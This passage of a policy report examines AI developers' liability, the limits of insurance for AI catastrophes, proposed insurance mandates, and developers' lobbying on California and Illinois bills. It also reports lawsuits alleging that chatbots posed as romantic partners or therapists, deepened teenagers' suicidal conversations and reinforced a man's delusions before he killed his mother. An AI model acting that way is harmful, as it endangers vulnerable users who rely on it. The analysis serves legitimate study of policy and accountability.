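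The objection is therefore strongest when everyone can see that a company's model caused the disaster. If a criminal had used the model as one of several tools, the developer might keep most of its customers and lose, say, only 10% of its value from lost business. It could still lose the other $45 billion under strict liability, and meeting the standard in return for a safe harbor would save it about $0.93 billion, roughly three times the cost of the standard.

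Neither fear nor liability has much effect on a company that underestimates the danger, as Trout expects the leading developers to do. Liability can even increase the danger after a first disaster. Ramakrishnan points out that a company facing a judgment it cannot pay has little left to lose, so it may rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

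## What insurers will and will not cover for AI developers

Insurance could cover damages that a developer cannot pay, but in late 2026 AI developers could buy very little coverage for a catastrophe. Specialist AI policies paid out at most about $50 million, or 1/2,000 of the $100 billion disaster in the earlier examples. Meanwhile, the richest developers had become far more able to pay damages themselves.

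### Exclusions and small policies

Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Insurers can add these exclusions to a business's general liability policy, which covers ordinary claims for injury and property damage. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions in 49 states by mid-2026. Verisk is considering more exclusions for AI agents, which act on their own.

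A filing only gives an insurer the right to use an exclusion. AIG, one of the largest American insurers, adopts Verisk's forms automatically and has no current plans to apply this exclusion. Businesses have therefore lost less cover so far than the number of filings suggests.

An exclusion's reach also depends on its wording. Some exclusions apply to claims "for" a particular kind of AI loss, while others apply to any claim "arising out of" what an AI system produced. If a restaurant poisons a customer after following a chatbot's advice on storing fish, the broader wording might let the insurer refuse to pay for an ordinary case of food poisoning. CSIS, a Washington think tank, criticizes a version from the insurer W.R. Berkley that excludes any "actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its coverage just because the plaintiff's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint.

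Developers also have ordinary business insurance, but it would probably not cover a catastrophe. Trout notes that existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout on each claim.

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that from its own funds to settle a single copyright case.

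George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." His company hopes to fill that shortage, which gives him an interest in stressing it, but Anthropic has told investors much the same. In October 2026 it published the prospectus for its share sale, followed on November 17 by *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The National Law Review quotes the prospectus as warning that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expects such a loss.

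Insurers are reluctant to cover AI mainly because one faulty model could harm thousands of their customers at once. An insurer might have 1,000 customers, each with $25 million of cover and a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. If the accidents are independent, about ten customers claim each year and the insurer pays around $250 million. If one faulty model would cause all the claims at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $25 billion in a bad one. The average annual cost is the same, but the insurer needs about a hundred times as much money available in the second case.

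Insurers also know too little about the models. Some developers give only selected customers access to their most capable systems, so underwriters may be unable to test those systems. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

### Whether frontier developers can pay

In December 2025 Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages. He chose that figure because it is about the most insurance any single company can buy. The largest individual policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, are worth a few billion dollars, and some companies hold several. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, which also has to back the country's home, car and business policies.

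He concluded that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could almost certainly pay, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. He thought smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere would plausibly go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was likely to have the cash and investors might not supply it after a disaster. He then put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion.

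That estimate is now badly out of date. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but most of this came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can swap for shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The operating loss was only $693 million. OpenAI has postponed its listing until next year, so outsiders know less about its finances.

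The table compares three amounts of damages with Trout's limit for insurance, Anthropic's $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments, and the 2025 finances of the four large listed companies.

| Damages | Most that insurance could pay | Anthropic | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | All of it | Takes 15% of its cash and investments | Could pay |
| $100 billion | 20% | Takes 76% of its cash and investments | Could probably pay |
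| $1 trillion | 2% | Cash and investments cover 13% | More than the company's net assets |

Anthropic could therefore pay $20 billion without help from insurers or investors. It could also pay $100 billion if it had to pay now, but it needs the money for other things. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A major lawsuit can take years, and the company might have spent much of its cash by the end. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers would compete with the victims for what was left.

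Whether Anthropic could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster depends on how much investors would pay for its shares. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. In principle, it could sell shares to pay damages. But customers would probably leave after a disaster on that scale, and regulators might stop the company from selling its models. If those losses alone cut its value by more than a third, the whole company would be worth less than the $1 trillion it owed.

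On these figures, the lobbying argument applies to the richest developers much better than it did in 2025. A company that can pay the full $100 billion would accept the $0.3 billion safe harbor in the first section's example, even if victims could prove fault only a quarter of the time. A startup with $1 billion would refuse it, because its expected loss under strict liability is at most $20 million.

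To his surprise, Trout concluded that competition is a bigger problem for the industry than judgment-proofness, the inability to pay for all the harm a company might cause. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Developers have a strong commercial reason to stop their models from making things up, because customers notice. A precaution against a rare disaster attracts few customers, and a company that delays a product to take it may fall behind its competitors. If Trout is right, being able to pay for an accident does not guarantee that a developer will take enough care to prevent one.

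### A mandate for the largest risks

Trout proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells up to $50 million of cover for AI risks to each customer. He states that AIUC did not fund the research. A mandate could still increase demand for the company's expertise.

He first describes a mandate he thinks would fail. It would require many AI developers and users to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete for these customers, perhaps by charging too little, and would learn about the risk only as claims came in. If the law let them exclude catastrophes, they would. The largest technology companies would insure through captives, subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. A captive moves money within one group, so no outsider gains a financial reason to check the parent's precautions.

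His preferred version works as follows:

1. The law applies only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks. Policies may not exclude biological or nuclear harm or the failure of critical infrastructure.
2. Each developer must carry a large amount of cover, perhaps $2 billion or more.
3. Captives do not count, and the insurer must have a high rating for financial strength.
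4. The government encourages the developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear utilities did.
5. If they fail to agree, the government makes existing insurers provide the cover jointly, at higher premiums.

The size of the requirement is meant to push developers toward a single specialized insurer. Trout learned from insurers that a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with a typical 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber insurance. He expects the ordinary market to offer no cover above about $500 million.

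At a premium of 10% of coverage, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. That is less than 0.5% of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its second-quarter rate of $11.6 billion per quarter. The same premium would have been twice Cohere's annualized revenue in 2025. This is one reason to limit the mandate to the largest developers or scale it with the size of a company's operations.

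A mutual would return any surplus to its members. Having no rivals, it would also be freer to pay for safety research.

A single insurer covering all AI developers could resist higher safety standards under negligence. If one developer adopted a better precaution and courts came to expect it from the others, the insurer would face more claims. Trout concludes that the insurer would want every developer to meet the existing standard but might have little interest in raising it. This is one of his reasons for preferring strict liability.

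The plan also risks halting frontier AI development by accident if the law requires cover that nobody will sell. Trout does not want that, so the government would need to have the joint scheme ready before the requirement took effect.

### Pricing an unknown risk

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout concedes that this would be hard, but he thinks a government agency would struggle too, since most of the experts work for the developers. A mutual insurer owned by the developers could borrow some of their engineers. An insurer can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard, even if the insurer cannot calculate how much the safeguard is worth.

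He adds that crude pricing would still do some good. If premiums rose with the scale of a developer's operations, the developer would pay more for releasing a risky model more widely and so would have a reason to limit the release. But two developers of the same size would pay the same premium even if one took much more care.

Insurers' record with other catastrophes is mixed. Trout finds that they have priced nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths fairly well, because they knew about the danger even when they were unsure of its size. They were unprepared for terrorism on the scale of September 11, 2001, and for the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. He would therefore require the AI insurer to search systematically for new threats. That would help with dangers people can imagine in advance, but a new kind of AI failure might not be one of them.

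Another objection is that legislators might treat the mandate as a substitute for regulation and never build an agency that understands AI. Trout replies that private and public rules can support each other. Insurers have sometimes tested a safety measure and then lobbied for a law requiring it, as they did with air bags, and the threat of government action often keeps private regulators strict. That threat is credible only if the government can carry it out, so his reply assumes that the government keeps developing its own expertise. He accepts that the question needs a fuller answer.

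An insurer might also lobby against wider liability for its customers. But Trout cites a study that found surprisingly little sign of the insurance lobby's influence on state laws limiting lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s.

### The view that missing insurance holds AI back

Gregory Allen's September 2026 paper for CSIS argues that many businesses will treat an activity they cannot insure as almost illegal, and that if insurers keep withdrawing coverage, they could slow the spread of AI more than any law Congress has seriously considered.

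Developers' contracts also limit how much their customers can recover. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, except for some intellectual property claims. A customer that paid $200,000 in that period and lost $5 million because of a faulty answer could recover at most $200,000 under those terms. The cap does not bind people outside the contract, who would be most of the victims of a catastrophe.

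Allen cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, in which more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. The survey shows demand for insurance, but not that companies without it use less AI. Anthropic's revenue rose about fourteenfold in the year to mid-2026, while insurers were filing their exclusions. Abraham and Sharkey, who expect the market to supply cover, point out that older policies already pay some AI claims.

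Allen proposes four remedies, beginning with a national database of AI incidents so that insurers can learn how often systems fail. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously in return for some protection from penalties, as pilots do. Reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure would be mandatory. He would also have state and federal officials review the exclusions and make every insurer declare which of its policies cover AI.

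His third remedy is a government backstop for losses too large for insurers, an idea also raised by some people in the industry. The last is to license private organizations to check AI systems against safety standards. Connecticut has passed a law to test this from July 2027. Passing an inspection will count as evidence in court. A bill in Ohio would go further by having courts presume that a company was not liable for the kinds of harm the inspection covered. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as deceiving the inspectors.

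The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed inspectors, sponsored the paper. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors, as banks did with the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that the state would license the inspectors and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar inspectors' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The ban removes one conflict of interest, but an inspector would still depend on fees from developers who could hire someone more lenient. The Ohio bill would give companies something close to a safe harbor, so its value to the public would depend on how demanding the inspections were.

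### Where the insurer's interest ends

Allen and Trout focus mostly on losses of different sizes. Bloomberg Law gives examples of severe but insurable AI accidents, such as an agent that makes unauthorized payments or a robot that injures workers. If such an accident costs $30 million and the policy limit is $50 million, the insurer bears nearly the whole loss. The insurer therefore gains from preventing the accident, and can also win customers by passing the savings on in lower premiums, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. AIUC sells cover only to companies that pass an audit against its own safety standard, with new tests every quarter.

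Some AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. That exclusion could apply to most frontier models, since Anthropic tells investors that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

Insurers have much less reason to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose a developer carries the $2 billion policy in Trout's plan and a precaution would cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The precaution saves the public an expected $1 billion but saves the insurer only $20 million, because the insurer never pays more than $2 billion. Like a judgment-proof company, it doesn't bear the losses above that limit. Even a $20 billion policy would raise the insurer's saving to only $200 million.

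Trout's best answer is that the same faults may cause both moderate and extreme disasters. An insurer that made a developer fix its security to prevent a $2 billion loss might also prevent a much larger one. But this would not help with a danger that does not first show up in smaller accidents.

The remaining loss would fall on the developer, the victims or the government. In July 2026, 37 authors, including AIUC staff and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, outlined a plan for sharing such losses, modeled on nuclear insurance. Private insurers would cover about the first $500 million, an industry fund would cover the next low tens of billions, and the government would cover the rest. With a $20 billion fund, taxpayers would pay $79.5 billion of a $100 billion disaster and nearly 98% of a $1 trillion one.

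A free government backstop that also relieved developers of liability above the industry fund would come close to immunity and weaken their support for safety rules. Trout has proposed charging developers a risk-based premium for the government's share. Congress could also refuse the backstop to any developer that fell short of a safety standard, which would give the companies with the most to lose in court a reason to accept the standard.

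## Lawsuits over chatbot deaths and what AI companies changed afterwards

Since October 2024, families have filed dozens of lawsuits over suicides and killings that they blame on chatbots. These are the first serious injury suits against AI developers and an early test of how the companies react when they may have to pay for harm. No one has yet sued a developer over a disaster too large to insure. Within about a year of the first suit, Character.AI and OpenAI had both restricted what minors could do with their chatbots, though each had other reasons to act.

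### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, grew attached to one of these chatbots and died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. Garcia (2025) told senators in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* that the chatbot had presented itself as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist, and that the app had no way to alert an adult when her son mentioned suicide.

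Garcia's strict product liability claim depended on the app being a product, but the company called it a service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. A claim that the app failed to check users' ages would concern its design.

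The company also argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred every claim. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. She drew on a Supreme Court justice's doubt about whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to a language model.

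Eric Goldman, a law professor, thinks Conway was plainly wrong because words strung together are speech, whoever produced them. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he also rejects her distinction between design and ideas, arguing that nobody can describe a defect in a chatbot without describing what it tells people. This is a problem for claims that a chatbot was too flattering or did too much to keep a user talking, but less so for claims about missing age checks. Goldman argued that the government cannot require age checks online, but the Supreme Court weakened that objection in June 2025 by upholding a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages.

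Conway also let Garcia pursue Google, both as the maker of a component and for knowingly helping to distribute a defective product. Google had developed the underlying technology and supplied computing power. Shavell listed holding a richer partner liable as one remedy when a company cannot pay, and a young company like Character Technologies might not be able to. Goldman fears that the component theory would stop developers from letting other companies build on their models.

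As part of the case against Google, Garcia alleged that the company's employees had studied the model's dangers. Conway found that this could support an inference that Google knew about the defect. Companies that worry that testing their models will create evidence against them could point to that ruling.

In July 2025 Conway refused to send her decision to an appeals court early (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle this and other suits over harm to young users, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The settlement meant that no appeals court reviewed her rulings on products and speech, and other judges do not have to follow them.

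### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They alleged that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under the Hand formula, it is hard for a company to argue that a precaution is too expensive when it already has the technology.

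OpenAI denied in November that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, because its terms forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. A jury could take the referrals to help as evidence that the safeguards worked, or that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversation continued.

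In February 2026, an order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped the case with 11 other California suits and paused them all until a single judge could take charge. OpenAI supported the grouping, but the Raines, who had sued months before the others, opposed it. In July, lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) expected the litigation to last for years.

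### Suits over violence against others

Some later suits concern people who never used the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The executor of her estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him. Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court over his suicide. Both suits claim strict liability and negligence, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the Soelberg suit in favor of the Adams suit, but has not decided whether OpenAI is liable in either.

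Adams never accepted OpenAI's terms of use, so the company cannot blame her for breaking them. She also could not have protected herself by choosing a safer chatbot. In both respects she is more like the victims of a catastrophe than Setzer or Raine is.

Survivors and victims' families have also sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that OpenAI is not liable for criminals' use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November 2026, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

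A developer whose model had helped a terrorist would probably make the same arguments. If courts accept them, developers will be less likely to have to pay for that kind of disaster, and any safe harbor from that liability will be worth less to them.

The argument about factual information has an old precedent, in which two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide sued its publisher. A federal appeals court ruled against them because the threat of liability could silence authors. The free speech group FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* warns that chatbot developers facing broad liability would withhold useful advice on repairs or cleaning chemicals. The precedent applies better to a single wrong answer than to Soelberg's case, in which the complaint describes a chatbot that developed his delusions over many conversations.

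Courts can also order a company to prevent harm. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026 because she believed her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. A judge made the company keep his account locked for several weeks. An order like this works even against a company that has no money, but someone has to know about the danger in time to ask for it, and the victims of a sudden catastrophe would not know.

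### What the companies changed

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces stricter content limits for minors and a notice after an hour of use | Users' safety |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for users under 18 | News reports and regulators' questions |
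| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages in order to apply its limits for teenagers | Protecting teenagers |
| January 2026 | OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, back a joint California ballot measure on chatbots and children | Protecting children |

No company gave the lawsuits as its reason in these announcements, but the timing suggests that they mattered. Character.AI announced its first changes in the week Garcia sued, and OpenAI published its plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued.

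Others give the lawsuits more credit. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents several of the families, links Character.AI's new age limit both to its own litigation and to investigations by state attorneys general. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* attributes OpenAI's ban on discussing suicide with minors to the Raine case, and adds that the company relaxed some of its other mental health restrictions a month later.

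The companies' silence about the lawsuits is only weak evidence that they ignored them. A company that publicly linked a new safeguard to a death would give the plaintiffs a statement to use against it. California's supreme court also ruled in 1974 that people suing under strict liability may use a manufacturer's later improvements as evidence. That rule could in principle have discouraged OpenAI from adding parental controls, but OpenAI added them five weeks after the Raines sued.

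It is hard to tell how much the changes helped. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents say that ChatGPT drew him into dark conversations about philosophy from January, months after the parental controls appeared. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they also say that OpenAI never warned them, although he had asked about ending his life 23 days before his death. At launch, the controls could alert only parents who had linked their accounts to their child's. The family's claims are untested, but a safeguard that parents have to switch on won't protect many of the children who need it.

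### Other reasons to act

The companies faced pressure from several sources in the same few months. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Forty-four attorneys general wrote to AI companies about child safety on August 25, the day before the Raines sued. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and Google's parent, to explain how they protected young users.

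Companies also faced new legislation. In October California's governor signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and lets people injured by violations sue. On October 28 two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and Character.AI announced its own restriction the next day. The company must have prepared the change before the bill was introduced, but it could see what Congress was considering.

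The lawsuits partly caused these pressures. Garcia campaigned for SB 243 and urged senators to protect families' right to sue under state product liability law. Her case gave legislators a named child and a detailed account of his conversations. A suit can therefore change a company's behavior through publicity, even if the company could easily pay the damages. Court records similarly damaged the tobacco companies' reputations.

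Verdicts against social media companies are a less likely cause of these changes. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that juries in New Mexico and California found prominent platforms liable for harm to minors in March 2026. The main chatbot restrictions were in place by then, though the upcoming trials may still have worried lawyers at every company with teenage users.

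Comparing companies helps only a little in judging whether lawsuits caused these changes. Meta said in August 2025 that it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, although the early chatbot death suits had targeted its competitors. Press reports and a Senate inquiry explain Meta's decision better than fear of a suit like Raine's. But Meta also faced thousands of claims over social media, so it was under legal pressure too.

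Anthropic seems a better comparison in one respect, because it has had little part in the chatbot death litigation. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents the Raines, lists Claude among the products named in AI lawsuits, but its list includes copyright claims. But Anthropic already limited Claude to adults, so it had much less to change. A company's choice of customers probably affected both how many suits it faced and what safeguards it needed.

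Character.AI made the most drastic change, and it had faced such suits the longest. This pattern fits the liability explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that a company selling conversations with fictional characters would attract the most concern from parents and regulators even if no one could sue it.

### From opposing a bill to sponsoring a ballot measure

There is less evidence on how the lawsuits affected lobbying. In 2025 technology trade groups fought another California bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. The governor vetoed it in October. OpenAI filed its own ballot measure on child safety in December and merged it with Common Sense Media's in January 2026.

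OpenAI's ballot measure looks like the change of position the lobbying argument predicts, since the company proposed it while facing a growing number of suits, but OpenAI had good reason to do so even if no family had sued. Common Sense Media had already filed a stricter measure in October, which gave OpenAI a reason to offer a milder one and then negotiate. OpenAI had also introduced parental controls and announced its plans for estimating users' ages, so rules requiring similar steps would have required little extra work from it and bound its competitors.

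OpenAI continued to resist liability in court. Nine months after it joined forces with Common Sense Media, it was arguing in Florida that ChatGPT was not a product. One would expect a company that prefers regulation to lawsuits to support safety rules while resisting liability. However, complying with SB 243 does not protect companies from other claims, the way a safe harbor would.

### How quickly the lawsuits worked

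Liability became a serious threat between October 2024, when Garcia sued Character.AI, and May 2025, when Judge Conway let her case proceed. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat 13 months after Garcia sued, and OpenAI moved toward supporting a rule after 14 to 15 months. California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. Both companies responded much faster than Philip Morris, which began campaigning for regulation six years after the first state sued the tobacco industry.

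It is slow compared with the pace of AI progress. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of the tasks AI systems can usually complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, was doubling about every four months. At that rate, AI systems could usually complete tasks nine or ten times as long after 13 months.

| Interval | Months | Growth in task length |
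|---|---|---|
| Raine suit to OpenAI's parental controls | 1 | About 1.2 times |
| Garcia suit to Conway's ruling | 7 | About 3.4 times |
| Raine suit to the July 2026 hearing on how the cases should proceed | 11 | About 6.7 times |
| Garcia suit to the end of open-ended chat for minors | 13 | About 9.5 times |

Companies therefore responded to new lawsuits much faster than courts could decide them. The California cases focus on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and a jury may not judge its design until several newer generations have replaced it. For harm to teenagers, the delay matters less than one would expect from these figures, because a model that completes longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous to a lonely child. The delay matters more for cyberattacks, where a model that can work alone for longer may do more damage.

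### Small harms and catastrophes

OpenAI claimed over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to a filing by lawyers for some of the families. If a chatbot with that many users seriously harmed one in 10 million of them each year, it would have about 70 victims a year, enough to establish a pattern. A company can add a safeguard and see whether fewer people are hurt, but developers might have no chance to learn this way from an engineered pandemic.

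The victims are also easy to identify, and their chat histories record what the model told them. Even so, OpenAI's defense in Raine centers on disputing causation, which would be harder to prove against a developer whose model a criminal had downloaded.

The largest AI companies could pay the damages for chatbot deaths even if 50 suits cost $20 million each, or $1 billion in total. The judgment-proof problem, in which damages exceed what a company can pay, therefore does not weaken their incentive to prevent each death, though it could weaken their incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

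OpenAI has also given up little by taking precautions so far, since it kept its adult customers and most of its teenage ones. Character.AI gave up more. None of these suits has tested whether fear of liability would make a developer delay its best model for months while a competitor released one, which preventing a catastrophe might require.

The legal rulings apply more readily to catastrophes than the incentives do. After a catastrophe, it would still matter whether a model is a product, whether its output is protected speech, whether a supplier shares the blame and whether a developer must guard against a user's crimes. Families' lawsuits are producing the first rulings on these questions, in cases where developers can afford the damages. Developers can use those rulings to estimate what a larger disaster would cost them.

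## What AI developers have asked legislators for, 2024 to 2026

Bills about AI catastrophes would require more of developers than safeguards for teenagers do, and OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to them differently. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have freed developers from most liability for large disasters. That November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for strict federal safety rules and said obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits. If fear of lawsuits were leading both companies to support regulation, we would expect them to ask for something in between, a demanding standard with a safe harbor for companies that meet it.

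### SB 1047 and two other early bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, about two months before the first suit over a chatbot death. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care, as in negligence law, to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could sue a company that broke the law, and the bill offered no safe harbor.

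OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of the state. Anthropic asked for changes in a July letter. It wanted the state to drop most enforcement that would take place before any harm occurred, and to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. The quality of a company's safety plan would then help a court decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. Legislators made some of these changes, and in August Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

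Anthropic asked for lawsuits in place of some regulation, the opposite of what the lobbying argument predicts. That preference makes sense under a weak negligence rule. In the earlier example, the company with $50 billion in assets expected to lose $0.25 billion to lawsuits, less than the $0.3 billion a safety standard would cost it.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but existing law still determines who pays for a catastrophe.

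The European Union considered making negligence claims easier to win. Its proposed AI Liability Directive, published in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had led to the harmful output. If these changes had raised victims' chance of proving fault from one in four to one in two, the $50 billion company's expected liability would have doubled to $0.5 billion, and the $0.3 billion safe harbor would have become worth having. Technology trade associations lobbied against the directive. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

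In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their products to serve clients. If a doctor relied on a faulty AI diagnosis, the patient could sue the doctor but usually not the developer. To qualify, the developer would have to publish documents describing how the model was tested, what its limits are and what instructions shape its behavior. Developers would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct. Congress has not passed the bill, and it has little to do with catastrophes. But it set a pattern that Illinois legislators applied to catastrophes the next year, in which developers who publish certain documents escape liability for ordinary carelessness.

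### OpenAI's bill and Anthropic's bill in Illinois

OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444, under which a frontier developer would not be liable for a disaster that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did more than $1 billion of property damage, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protection would apply even if a model had helped someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing it, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

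The difference between recklessness and negligence would decide many cases. A company that skips an important safety test because it is in a hurry is probably negligent. A company that runs the test, sees a serious danger and releases the model anyway is reckless. SB 3444 would have made only the second company pay, which would have given developers a reason not to run the test.

The bill also ended a careless developer's liability once its model had killed 100 people. If each death led to $10 million in damages, the developer could owe $900 million for 90 deaths but nothing for 100. The ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's model bill, instead imposes strict liability once 100 people have died.

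Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that SB 3444 set "the bar very low", since companies that do something highly dangerous are typically liable regardless of fault. Courts may never apply that standard, called strict liability, to AI, but the bill also demanded much less of developers than negligence law does. Weil, who has helped legislators write bills with the opposite aim, called the bill "pretty indefensible".

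The bill is easier to defend for startups, which couldn't pay for the worst disasters anyway, so their victims would lose less than they appear to. But the richest developers could now pay $100 billion, and even a bankrupt company would leave something for its victims.

On the scale from immunity to open liability, SB 3444 is close to immunity. If victims could prove recklessness in only one case in 50, the $50 billion company's expected liability would fall from $0.25 billion under weak negligence to $0.02 billion. The company would save $0.23 billion and pay only for a document. It would refuse a safe harbor that cost $0.3 billion, so we could not infer from its support for SB 3444 whether it would accept a real standard.

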